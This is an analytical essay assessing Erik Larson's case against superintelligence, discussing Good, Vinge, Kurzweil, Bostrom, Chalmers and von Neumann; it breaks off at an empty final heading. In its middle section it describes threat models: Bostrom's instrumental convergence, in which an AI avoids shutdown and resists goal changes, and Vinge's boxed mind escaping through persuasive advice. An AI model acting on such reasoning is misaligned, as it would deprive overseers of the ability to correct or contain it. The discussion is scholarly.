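# Erik J. Larson's case against superintelligence and the Singularity

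## The idea of an intelligence explosion, and who Larson is

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design ever better machines, leaving human intelligence far behind. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. Writers now call the resulting machines "superintelligence", and the moment when machines overtake us, beyond which nobody can foresee events, "the Singularity". Much of the worry about AI grew out of this idea. If it is right, people may get only one chance to set the goals of something far more intelligent than they are. Erik J. Larson thinks the idea rests on a mistake about what intelligence is.

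### Larson and "the myth"

Larson is an American computer scientist and entrepreneur who has specialised in natural language processing, which tries to get machines to handle ordinary speech and writing. In the early 2000s he worked at Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, a long-running attempt to write out common sense by hand as logical rules. He received a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Texas at Austin in 2009, with a dissertation that was partly linguistics and computer science. That same year he founded a company to sort public documents by machine, with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He had therefore worked in both of AI's main traditions, one based on rules and the other on learning from data. He told Tech Monitor that working on both made it clear to him that "we were just missing something central". His book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (Larson,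 2021) came out of this experience.

Larson uses "the myth" to mean the belief that human-level AI, and then superintelligence, are inevitable and that we are already on the path to them. He does not say that human-level AI is impossible. He calls its future "a scientific unknown" and concedes that he cannot prove machine overlords will never appear. He retells how Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of an atomic bomb a day before Leo Szilard worked out the nuclear chain reaction, as a reminder not to bet against science. He objects that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable and nobody knows a route to it. At times he goes further and writes flatly that we have not set out on the path at all, which does not follow from our not knowing the path.

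The positive half of the book concerns inference. Deduction draws out what must follow from given rules, and induction generalises from examples. Abduction is an informed guess at an explanation: the street is wet, so it probably rained. Larson holds that early AI explored deduction, that modern machine learning explores induction, and that general intelligence depends on abduction, which nobody knows how to program. He also holds that none of the three reduces to another, so getting better at induction will not produce abduction. According to a review from the Independent Institute, the argument concludes that computers do not have human-level intelligence. That conclusion applies only to existing computers, and Larson deliberately leaves open what a later discovery might make possible.

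Larson traces the myth to two errors. The "intelligence error," which he attributes to Alan Turing, is reducing human intelligence to problem-solving. The "superintelligence error" is believing that a machine with human-level intelligence could design a more intelligent one, and so on. Some of the people he accuses made better arguments than his summaries suggest.

### Turing and Good

In 1950 Turing gave the field its first workable target, a test based on a party game in which an interrogator tries to tell a hidden man from a hidden woman by their answers to questions. Turing replaced the man and woman with a computer and a person. He argued that if the interrogator, reading typed replies, cannot pick out the computer, we have no good reason to call it unintelligent. This replaced the question of whether a machine can think, which nobody could settle, with one that an experiment could settle.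 Turing also suggested that a machine could learn, so its builders might not have to write the whole mind in advance.

In 1951, Turing said that thinking machines, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the remark in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject.

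Turing's machines were to improve by learning. Good's improve by design. Good had broken codes with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime cryptography centre, and was among the first advocates of the Bayesian approach to statistics, as Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* records. He made his argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and it takes only a few lines:

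1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. An intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

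The argument is more rigorous than it looks. Suppose humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine. By definition it designs machines better than they do, so it can produce a machine better than itself. That machine is a better designer still, so it can do the same. But the definition doesn't guarantee how large each improvement will be. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the whole endless series would add up to only twice the first gain. Machines would keep getting better forever without an explosion. "Unquestionably" is therefore too strong, and later defenders of the idea have had to address the returns on each round of improvement.

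Good was more hopeful than his successors. He claimed that the survival of man "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" (quoted at organism.earth), and he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

Good's loop starts from a machine that already outclasses every human at everything, including machine design. Larson usually attacks a loop that starts at human level. He paraphrases Good as saying that a machine that reaches human-level intelligence can go on to surpass it, and then asks why humans, who have human-level intelligence, have never designed anything smarter than themselves. The question doesn't apply to what Good wrote, because Good never supposed that human-level ability was enough. But Good also doesn't explain in this argument how anyone would get to the first ultraintelligent machine, and the writers who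 came after him did claim that the last stretch, from human level upward, would be short.

### The Singularity

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in the 1950s. John von Neumann, one of the architects of the digital computer, had talked about the ever accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined, for instance because it goes to infinity. Von Neumann was apparently thinking of ordinary technical progress, not superhuman minds.

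That last observation comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who made the term famous. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that superhuman intelligence is the essence of the Singularity, and that without it we would merely get more technical riches than we could absorb. He predicted that we would have the technological means to create it within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He thought superhuman intelligence might arise in a single computer or a large network, from people merging so closely with their machines that the pair counted as superhuman, or from biologists improving the human brain.

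Vinge used an analogy to explain why this would cause a break in history. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. A mind that ran those experiments much faster still would stand to us roughly as we stand to the animals, and it could work on designing the next mind. Vinge dealt only briefly with the step that Good left out, from matching human intelligence to exceeding it. He wrote that if we can match human intelligence in a machine, there is "little doubt" that we can build something more intelligent shortly afterwards. It is this claim that Larson's objection fits.

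Vinge thought the Singularity was inevitable only if it was possible, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He granted that the philosophers' arguments against machine minds might be right, or that single neurons might compute so much that the hardware of 1993 was ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, he wrote, hardware progress would level off and the runaway would never come. But if the Singularity was possible, he didn't think bans would prevent it. He argued that any advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a government that banned it would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

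Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on text-to-speech systems, dropped most of the conditions. According to his "law of accelerating returns," the gap between major innovations keeps shrinking. Larson illustrates this with paper, which appeared in the second century, and the printing press, which followed about twelve hundred years later; electronic computing arrived in the 1940s and the internet less than thirty years after that. Kurzweil's explanation is that each generation of tools helps to build the next, and that when one technology nears its limits another takes over, as the transistor did from the vacuum tube. From this pattern he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the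 time of writing. He expected people to merge with the machines, and welcomed it.

Good proposes a mechanism for an intelligence explosion, and he could be right about it even though his date was badly wrong. Kurzweil instead extends a trend, which lets him name a year without knowing how anyone will build a superintelligent machine. His prediction depends on the trend continuing and on it tracking the right quantity.

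### Bostrom's version

The most careful statement of the view is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* quotes his definition of a superintelligence as any intellect that does far better than today's ablest people "across many very general cognitive domains". Because the definition requires superiority in many domains, it excludes a pocket calculator, which beats everybody at arithmetic, and a sniffer dog, which beats everybody at finding drugs.

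Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing one. A quality superintelligence may be no faster than a human but is much smarter, in the way that humans are smarter than other animals. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, reviewing the book in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, illustrated the three forms with Einstein: a mind that gets from the first idea of general relativity to the finished theory in an hour instead of a decade, a whole team of Einsteins, and the gap between Einstein and somebody much less able. Vinge had already doubted that speed alone amounts to much. He imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked whether a thousand years of living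 as a dog would add up to any human insight.

On the explosion itself, Bostrom replaces Good's "unquestionably" with a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. When it is high, a lot of effort produces only a small gain. At first the effort comes from human engineers. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself, and from then on optimization power grows as the system improves.

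If optimization power past the crossover is proportional to intelligence (I), how intelligence grows depends on recalcitrance, the denominator. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is also proportional to I, and intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I as the system gets smarter, the rate is proportional to I², and the solution reaches infinity in a finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the rate is constant and intelligence grows linearly. If it rises faster than that, progress slows down.

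The dispute is therefore about whether intelligence gets harder to improve as it grows, and how quickly the difficulty rises. Bostrom gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. For example, a project can buy more hardware, or a machine that has just learned to read can take in whole libraries. He concluded that the transition, if it came, would probably be fast. He had no measurements to support these reasons, and the formula does not provide the missing numbers. Koch pointed out that Bostrom also did not explain how to build the first such machine.

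Larson reads Bostrom as treating superintelligence as inevitable, which is unfair on the question of timing. Bostrom writes in his preface that his argument does not assume a breakthrough is close, and that machine superintelligence seems only "somewhat likely" this century. Larson's criticism fits Kurzweil much better.

### From superintelligence to danger

A superintelligent machine need not be a threat. To get from one to the other, Bostrom needs two more premises, and both concern goals.

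He calls the first the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill does not determine which ends to pursue. His stock example is a machine that is told to make paper clips and turns the planet into paper-clip factories. People often object that a really intelligent machine would see how stupid this is. Bostrom would answer that it might well understand that humans find it stupid without sharing their values. The thesis is a claim about what is possible, that high intelligence would not by itself keep engineers from ending up with a paper-clip maximiser, and not a prediction that they will.

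Bostrom calls the second premise instrumental convergence. It holds that machines with very different final goals would have reason to take some of the same intermediate steps, even without malice or an instinct for survival. More energy, material and computing power usually help a machine achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. A machine also cannot pursue its goal when it is off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown and a similar reason to stop people from rewriting its goals.

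Good's proviso that the machine be docile now looks much harder to meet. The obvious precaution is to lock the machine up, but Vinge thought this would fail. He asked readers to imagine being under house arrest, able to communicate only with captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he argued, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. According to Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, such concerns led Bostrom to conclude that advanced AI may pose a major existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future, and that governments should regulate its development heavily, perhaps limiting it to a small set of approved researchers.

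Neither premise about goals involves an explosion, or even superintelligence. Koch noted in Scientific American that the danger depends on a machine's ultimate goals and not on how smart it is. He wrote that a narrow system built to maximise investment returns at any cost could trigger a war and make billions from the stocks affected.

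## Larson's first objection: intelligence is more than problem-solving

Kurzweil, Bostrom and Good all assume that a machine could have more of something called intelligence. In the first two chapters of his book, Larson argues that they inherited from Turing the "intelligence error", the reduction of intelligence to problem-solving. He also charges that futurists treat intelligence as one quantity that engineers can keep increasing. This second charge follows only loosely from the first. Once intelligence means solving problems, it is natural to count the problems a machine can solve and expect the number to keep rising.

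### Intuition and ingenuity

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published a theorem about systems of mechanical rules that cover arithmetic and prove only true statements. He showed how to build, inside any such system, a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof in this system". If the system proved the statement, it would be proving a falsehood. So the statement has no proof, which makes it true. A person who already trusts the rules can see that it is true, although the rules will never produce it.

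In his 1938 doctoral thesis, Turing looked for a way around Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He tried adding new rules to cover the unprovable statement, but the stronger system has an unprovable statement of its own, and so on without end. He divided mathematical reasoning into two faculties, intuition and ingenuity. Intuition makes "spontaneous judgments which are not the result of conscious trains of reasoning". Ingenuity arranges propositions and diagrams so that nobody can seriously doubt the intuitive steps that remain. For example, a mathematician may judge by intuition that every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, while a detailed proof reaches the same conclusion by smaller steps that are less open to criticism. A machine could take over much of the ingenuity, but not the intuition. Larson reads intuition mainly as the power to choose which system to work in and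 which problems deserve attention.

By 1950 Turing had dropped the distinction, and Larson gives a fair account of why. A stronger computer can prove what a weaker one cannot, so nobody can point to a truth that people can see but every machine must miss. If people are very complicated computers, there are also truths they cannot see. Gödel's theorem therefore does not rule out machine minds. William Rapaport argues similarly in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition cannot be computed, and that no such argument has won general acceptance.

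Larson calls Turing's change of view a "radical about-face", but he needs a reason to think that the younger Turing was right. The biographical essay *Alan Turing* notes that in the 1930s Turing accepted uncritically that people recognize truth by intuition, and did not suggest what the brain does when this happens. He later came to think that a machine might do the same.

### The Bletchley argument

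Larson thinks Turing's wartime work changed his mind about machine intuition. At Bletchley Park, Turing worked on breaking Enigma, the machine that enciphered German military messages. The codebreakers would guess a stretch of the original German, such as a stock phrase in a weather report, and line it up against the cipher text. Turing's machine, the Bombe, then ran through possible Enigma settings and ruled out those that led to a contradiction. People checked the few that remained. According to Larson, this success suggested to Turing that a machine could have intuition, because mechanical search had solved a problem that insight could not.

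Larson draws the opposite lesson, that the Bombes "had to be pointed at something" by people. He concludes that the intelligence at Bletchley belonged to a large system of people, machines and luck, in which the machines eliminated wrong Enigma settings. Polish codebreakers had built a simpler machine by 1938, and Turing's colleague Gordon Welchman improved the Bombe's design. In April 1940 the British captured a German patrol boat carrying a trove of Enigma material. German commanders also helped the British by blaming spies instead of suspecting their cipher.

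This describes Bletchley well, but it is weak evidence that the war changed Turing's view. Larson quotes nothing in which Turing says it did, and *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* traces Turing's thinking about intelligent machinery to his 1936 paper as well as to Bletchley.

Larson also misdescribes one of the codebreakers' methods. He equates their "weight of evidence" with guessing, but Turing had made it a number, as Good explained in a 1979 paper on Turing's wartime statistics:

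weight of evidence = log₁₀ (probability of the clue if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the clue if it is false)

A clue that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false adds about 0.3 to the score. Clerks could add up the scores of independent clues until one hypothesis stood out. Turing had thus turned one part of guessing, judging whether a guess is any good, into arithmetic. Larson is right that people still had to come up with the guesses, but Turing had already moved the boundary between intuition and ingenuity once during the war.

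### Did Turing make the error?

*Intelligent Machinery*, Turing's 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, is the best evidence for Larson's reading, though Larson does not cite it in these chapters. In it, Turing took seriously the idea that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search, which comes close to reducing intelligence to problem-solving.

The same report also undermines Larson's claim that Turing disliked viewing intelligence as social or situational, which Larson supports with a single page of Andrew Hodges's biography. Turing wrote in it that "the isolated man does not develop any intellectual power", in a passage that Quotewise's *Alan Turing* reproduces. He thought that a person has to spend about twenty years absorbing other people's techniques, and may then make a very few discoveries to pass on. He concluded that the search for new techniques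 belongs to the human community as a whole, which is almost exactly the view Larson accuses him of rejecting.

The old distinction had not quite disappeared by 1948, when Turing wrote that discipline, the ability to follow instructions, is not enough for intelligence. He called the missing part initiative. He added that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself.

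Turing's most famous paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), doesn't fit the charge well either. Jack Copeland points out in his introduction to it that Turing offered the imitation game as a criterion for thinking, not a definition. Turing allowed that a machine might think and still fail the game because it thought too differently from a person. He recommended trying chess, but also giving a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English. In his sample conversation, the machine discusses poetry rather than solving a well-defined problem. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's sonnet, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan.

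Larson's label therefore fits some of Turing's successors better than it fits Turing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, defines intelligence as the efficient pursuit of objectives. Larson objects that this definition covers both Einstein working out relativity and a daisy turning towards the sun.

### What problem-solving leaves out

Larson proposes that the missing part is abduction, the informed guess at an explanation. He takes the idea from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought that even seeing an azalea as an azalea involves such a guess. It is hard to explain where the guess comes from. Dembski (2021), in *Review of Erik Larson's THE MYTH OF ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE*, gives the example of documents that vanish from a safe deposit box. A bank official may have stolen them, or a relative, or the local zookeeper, or they may have burst into flames.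 The list never ends, yet people go straight to the few explanations worth checking. In a note, Larson dismisses the existing attempts to program abduction, arguing that the older programs really used deduction and the newer ones really use induction. His claim that nobody knows how to program it is therefore hard to test, because a critic could dismiss any program that guesses well in the same way.

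Larson's emphasis on abduction also makes it harder for him to claim that intelligence is more than problem-solving. In *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review of the book in The New Atlantis, William Hasselberger observes that abduction is detective work, which aims at solving a problem. If abduction is the core of intelligence, then intelligence is a difficult kind of problem-solving after all. Hasselberger thinks Larson isn't radical enough, because people start friendships, keep journals and fall into conversation without an objective anyone could state beforehand, and they understand *Othello* because they know from their own lives why betrayal matters. In *Ghosts in the machine*, Broad (2021) makes the related complaint that Larson concentrates on reasoning and language and says little about the other senses, or about the prejudices that machines pick up from the text they learn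 from.

Bostrom could accept nearly all of this, because his definition of superintelligence concerns performance. A machine that far outdid people at science, engineering and strategy would meet that definition even if *Othello* meant nothing to it. The intelligence error counts against superintelligence only if it limits what machines can do. Larson argues that it does, and his argument is about learning.

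### Must a learning machine be narrow?

Turing argued that machines could overcome the narrowness of programs by learning. Larson replies that every learning system needs a bias, meaning a built-in preference for some patterns over others. He argues that a bias that helps with one task makes the system worse at others, so "success and narrowness are two sides of the same coin". For example, Facebook's face-recognition system hasn't learned to prepare tax returns. He supports the argument with the "no free lunch" theorem, which he credits to David Wolpert and William Macready.

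A small example shows how the theorem works. Three items are each labeled yes or no, so there are eight possible labelings. A learner is given the labels of the first two items and has to predict the third. If the first two are both yes, the third could be either yes or no, so any prediction is right in one labeling and wrong in the other. The same is true for every other pair of labels. Every learner is therefore right in four of the eight labelings, whether it uses a sophisticated method or always predicts no.

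This result depends on treating all eight labelings as equally likely. Suppose the two uniform ones, all yes and all no, are each three times as likely as each of the others. A learner that guesses "same again" when the first two labels match, and guesses anything when they don't, is right two times in three. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply to this learner because the labelings are no longer equally likely.

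Real problems are lopsided in this way. Goldblum and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) that real data sets share a great deal of simple structure and that neural networks favour simple patterns. They found that networks designed for images could pick up regularities even in tables of data unrelated to vision. This bias toward simplicity is useful almost everywhere. Larson is right that a learner without any bias is useless, but having a bias doesn't necessarily make a learner narrow.

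Larson's example had weakened before his book came out. He writes that a system that learns championship Go won't also learn championship chess. In 2018 Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaZero, a single learning method that reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The bias that made the method good at Go had not made it bad at chess. Larson was still right to the extent that each game needed its own training run, so no single trained network played all three.

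### Chollet and general intelligence

The no-free-lunch theorem also applies to brains, so if it ruled out general intelligence in machines, it would rule it out in people. François Chollet, an AI researcher whose 2017 essay Larson uses, accepts this. Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as writing that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that we know this "for a fact" from the theorem. Larson repeats the denial with approval, but a few pages later he writes of the general intelligence "we all display daily" and complains that machines have none.

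Larson can avoid the contradiction by giving the word "general" two meanings. Chollet denies that any mind is good at every possible problem. Larson could agree and still say that an ordinary person copes with an open-ended range of situations in a human world, which no machine did in 2021. This position is reasonable, but he can then no longer use the theorem to support his argument. The theorem concerns performance over all possible problems, and it doesn't show that a machine can't have people's everyday kind of generality.

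Larson has since revised his position. In *The Fiction of Generalizable AI* (Mind Matters, 2025), he writes that his book dealt almost exclusively with inference and that intelligence is inference plus learning. He draws on a 2019 paper by Chollet to propose that AI should mean getting machines to do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. This is a better target than abduction because people can test for it. But it also defines AI by tasks, so Larson now disagrees less with the problem-solving view than he did in 2021.

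### One scale or many?

Larson attacks the idea of intelligence as a single quantity mostly in passing, but in a note he cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who attacks it directly. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly also holds that an engineer can't optimise every dimension at once, so no single machine will do everything better than we do.

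The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop the point with more care in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). To get a single score for intelligence, someone has to list the kinds of task, weight them and add up the results. Another list with other weights would be about as plausible and could give a very different score. This is a problem for claims of exponential growth, because a growth curve needs a quantity to plot. Bostrom's formula for the rate of improvement has the same problem.

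But a machine can be smarter than a person even if intelligence has no single scale, because a machine that does better on every dimension is smarter however the dimensions are weighted. Bostrom's definition is slightly less demanding, since it requires superiority only in many domains. Kelly replies that trade-offs will prevent such superiority, but that is a prediction about engineering and doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also conclude that if machine abilities follow an unfamiliar pattern, a silly mistake that no person would make does not by itself show that a machine lacks general intelligence. This weakens Larson's case, which relies heavily on such mistakes.

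Researchers have tested whether language models' abilities fall on a common scale. David Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed the benchmark scores of 1,232 language models and found that one factor accounted for 85 percent of the variation. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors fitted better: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Both studies used text-based tests, and a common factor may partly reflect that some developers spend more on training than others. A common factor also describes only how models differ from one another, so a model could score highest on every test and still be far worse than people at some tasks.

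Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) measured this unevenness in *A Definition of AGI*. They took ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, made each worth ten points, and set 100 as the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 had full or nearly full marks for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but zero for storing new long-term memories. These models are now old, but their scores show how the total depends on the weights chosen. If memory storage counted three times as much and the other nine abilities were scaled down to keep the maximum at 100, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to about 44.

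### Conversation and mathematics

Larson wrote in 2021 that no computer had ever passed the Turing test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported one that did in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Interrogators chatted by text with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

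Larson could reasonably object to GPT-4.5's pass. He dismissed an earlier supposed pass by the chatbot Eugene Goostman, partly because the conversations lasted five minutes and the program posed as a Ukrainian teenager. GPT-4.5 also needed a persona, and its success rate fell to 36 percent without it. But Goostman fooled a third of its judges, while GPT-4.5 beat real people in a direct comparison. Larson had also taken the test seriously. In FARSIGHT's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, he said that it "still holds", though he wanted a conversation with empathy and understanding.

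His prediction about method was less accurate. In Mind Matters' *Did Alan Turing's Change of Heart Set AI on the Wrong Path?*, he said that a machine couldn't work out what to say next by ingesting a million earlier conversations: "That just won't work." Language models get most of their conversational ability from predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text, so he was wrong about what they would be able to do, though one can still doubt that they understand what they write.

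Recent results in mathematics bear on Turing's thesis. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them over a sign error (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). The Xena Project reported that about 45 percent came with proof code that a computer can check (*...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026). These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that success at one problem makes a learning system worse at the next, because the same model worked on all 372.

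But people had chosen the problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), reports that the model was given about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each. Larson uses "intuition" to mean choosing what to work on, and here that choice stayed outside the machine, as it had in 1938. Turing's definition was wider and included the unreasoned judgments a mathematician makes in the middle of a proof. The model had to work through its proofs without a person choosing each step, and a doctoral student who is given a problem by a supervisor still needs intuition to solve it. The manuscripts don't show whether the model has intuition in Larson's narrower sense, because OpenAI did not ask it to find problems that mathematicians would think worth solving.

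## Larson's second objection: no mind has designed a smarter mind

Larson's second objection to the intelligence explosion does not depend on his view of what intelligence is. An explosion requires machines that can design machines more intelligent than themselves, and in his third chapter Larson argues that nobody has a good reason to expect any. He calls expecting them the "superintelligence error". The chapter makes several separate arguments in about ten pages, and some are much better than others.

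### Alice, Bob and the Bob-Machine

Larson makes much of his case through a story about Alice, a brilliant AI researcher, and Bob, her dull neighbour. Bob is terrible at chess and has no gift for new ideas, but he has common sense and can hold a conversation, which puts him far ahead of any AI system of 2021. Alice wants to build a Bob-Machine, exactly as intelligent as Bob, and let it design its own successor.

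Alice divides intelligence into two parts. System X handles well-defined tasks such as chess. System Y is general intelligence, from reading the newspaper to original insight. She starts with System X and gives the machine a computer's memory, access to the web and flawless chess, but it only produces crackpot theories with more facts in them. Then she realises that Bob couldn't design a smarter Bob, so a Bob-Machine that matches him couldn't either. She tries again with Hugh Alexander, a chess champion who broke codes alongside Turing, hoping that a Hugh-Machine could design a machine as clever as Turing. But she only knows how to improve chess, arithmetic and memory, and the Hugh-Machine is equivalent to the Bob-Machine. She finally admits that she couldn't design a smarter Alice.

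Alice never manages to build System Y, which shows how hard human-level AI is, and that was a fair point in 2021. Larson then supposes that she has succeeded and argues that the Bob-Machine couldn't design a smarter mind because Bob couldn't, but this doesn't follow. Nobody has the plans for Bob, but Alice would have a record of how she built the Bob-Machine, and the machine could read it. She could also run a thousand copies, try a different change on each and keep whatever helps.

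Bob is also the wrong example, because he doesn't do AI research and nobody would expect a machine that matched him to be good at it. A machine that matched Alice at her own job would matter much more.

### Hardware and the missing mechanism

Larson complains that Good and Bostrom never specify how an ordinary intelligence becomes a "super" one. This is true of Good's few lines, but later writers at least said what would have to happen. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. The paper doesn't measure those returns.

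Larson rules out faster hardware as the mechanism, because adding memory to a MacBook doesn't make it more intelligent. The philosopher David Chalmers, who gave Good's argument its most careful form, agrees that speed is not intelligence. But speed determines how much research gets done in a year. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) quotes an early calculation by Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and the workers are programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers says physics would stop this long before infinity, and Yudkowsky later abandoned the estimate. The MacBook is also a poor comparison for a learning system. Extra memory does little for a finished program, but engineers who train a larger network on more data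 usually get a more capable one.

### Improvement without insight

Larson's simplest argument is that biology offers no example of anything intelligent designing a more intelligent version of itself. He thinks we would first have to understand how our own brains think, which we have been trying to do for millennia. He doubts that a machine would suddenly have the insight into its own mind that we lack. He also finds the idea circular, since it takes general intelligence to increase general intelligence.

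Larson is right that no mind has yet designed a smarter one, but people have had computers to try with for less than a century. Evolution is a more serious problem for his argument, because it produced human intelligence from far less intelligent ancestors without understanding anything. Chalmers uses this to argue that human-level machines are possible, since people can plan ahead and so should be able to do faster what evolution did without forethought. He grants that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. But evolution still shows that nobody has to understand a mind to improve it, and that general intelligence can arise from a process that has none.

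Training a neural network also produces abilities that nobody designed by insight. Engineers write a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the network to reduce its errors. They don't choose the numbers, and they often can't explain how the finished network does what it does. Larson could reply that evolution took aeons and that people still design the training procedures. Both are true, but they concern the speed of improvement and who sets it up, whereas he argued that improvement requires self-understanding.

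Chalmers also offers a reason why humans have never made smarter humans. He calls a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at sex doesn't produce smarter children, but programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are. If one of these methods produces a machine of human-level intelligence, its makers can improve the method to get a machine more intelligent than any human, and Good's loop starts only then.

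Chalmers wrote eleven years before Larson's book, but his argument applies closely to Alice's problem. Alice can take the first step past human level by scaling up whatever worked, so the Bob-Machine doesn't have to redesign itself. Chalmers admits that human intelligence might happen to lie at a peak with no easy path upward, though he finds this implausible.

He also shows that the argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. One ability, such as programming, is enough if it helps build systems with more of that ability and if other abilities we care about rise with it. This is a problem for Larson because programming involves a great deal of System X work.

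### Von Neumann's threshold

Larson claims that John von Neumann considered and rejected the idea of self-improving machines nearly two decades before Good wrote. In Larson's account, von Neumann explained in a 1948 talk at Princeton that a machine must contain the full design of anything it builds, so the builder is "necessarily more complicated, of a higher order, than the organization it synthesizes".

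Von Neumann did say this, in a December 1949 lecture that appears in his posthumous *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Larson quotes it as a conclusion, but it was the first half of a puzzle. Von Neumann told his audience that two opposite statements can each seem obvious. Machine tools are more complicated than the parts they make, so complication seems to decrease from maker to product. Yet today's organisms descend from much simpler ones, so it also seems to increase.

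Within a page of that sentence, von Neumann concludes that machines are limited to building less complicated machines only below a critical size. Above it, they can build machines more complex and more capable than themselves, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He was describing something very like an intelligence explosion, sixteen years before Good did, though Larson writes that he "was exploding the 'intelligence explosion'".

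He also sketched a machine that could reproduce. It has three parts: a constructor that builds any machine from a description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller that runs the other two. When the machine is given a description of itself, the copier duplicates the description, the constructor uses one copy to build a new machine, and the controller attaches the other copy to the offspring. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that this avoids an infinite regress because the machine follows the description once as instructions and copies it once without interpreting it, so the description never has to contain a description of itself. If someone adds a device to the description, the offspring will have that device even though its parent did not.

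None of this proves that an intelligence explosion will happen. Von Neumann had no measure of complication, which roughly meant the ability to do difficult things, and he warned that his claims would stay vague until somebody defined complication. He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts. A person or a lucky mutation also has to supply the description of the extra device, so the parent builds a better machine without inventing it. Larson could have based a good argument on that. He does say that von Neumann thought machines would need a creative spark and dismissed this as fiction, but he cites no source.

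### One mind against a civilisation

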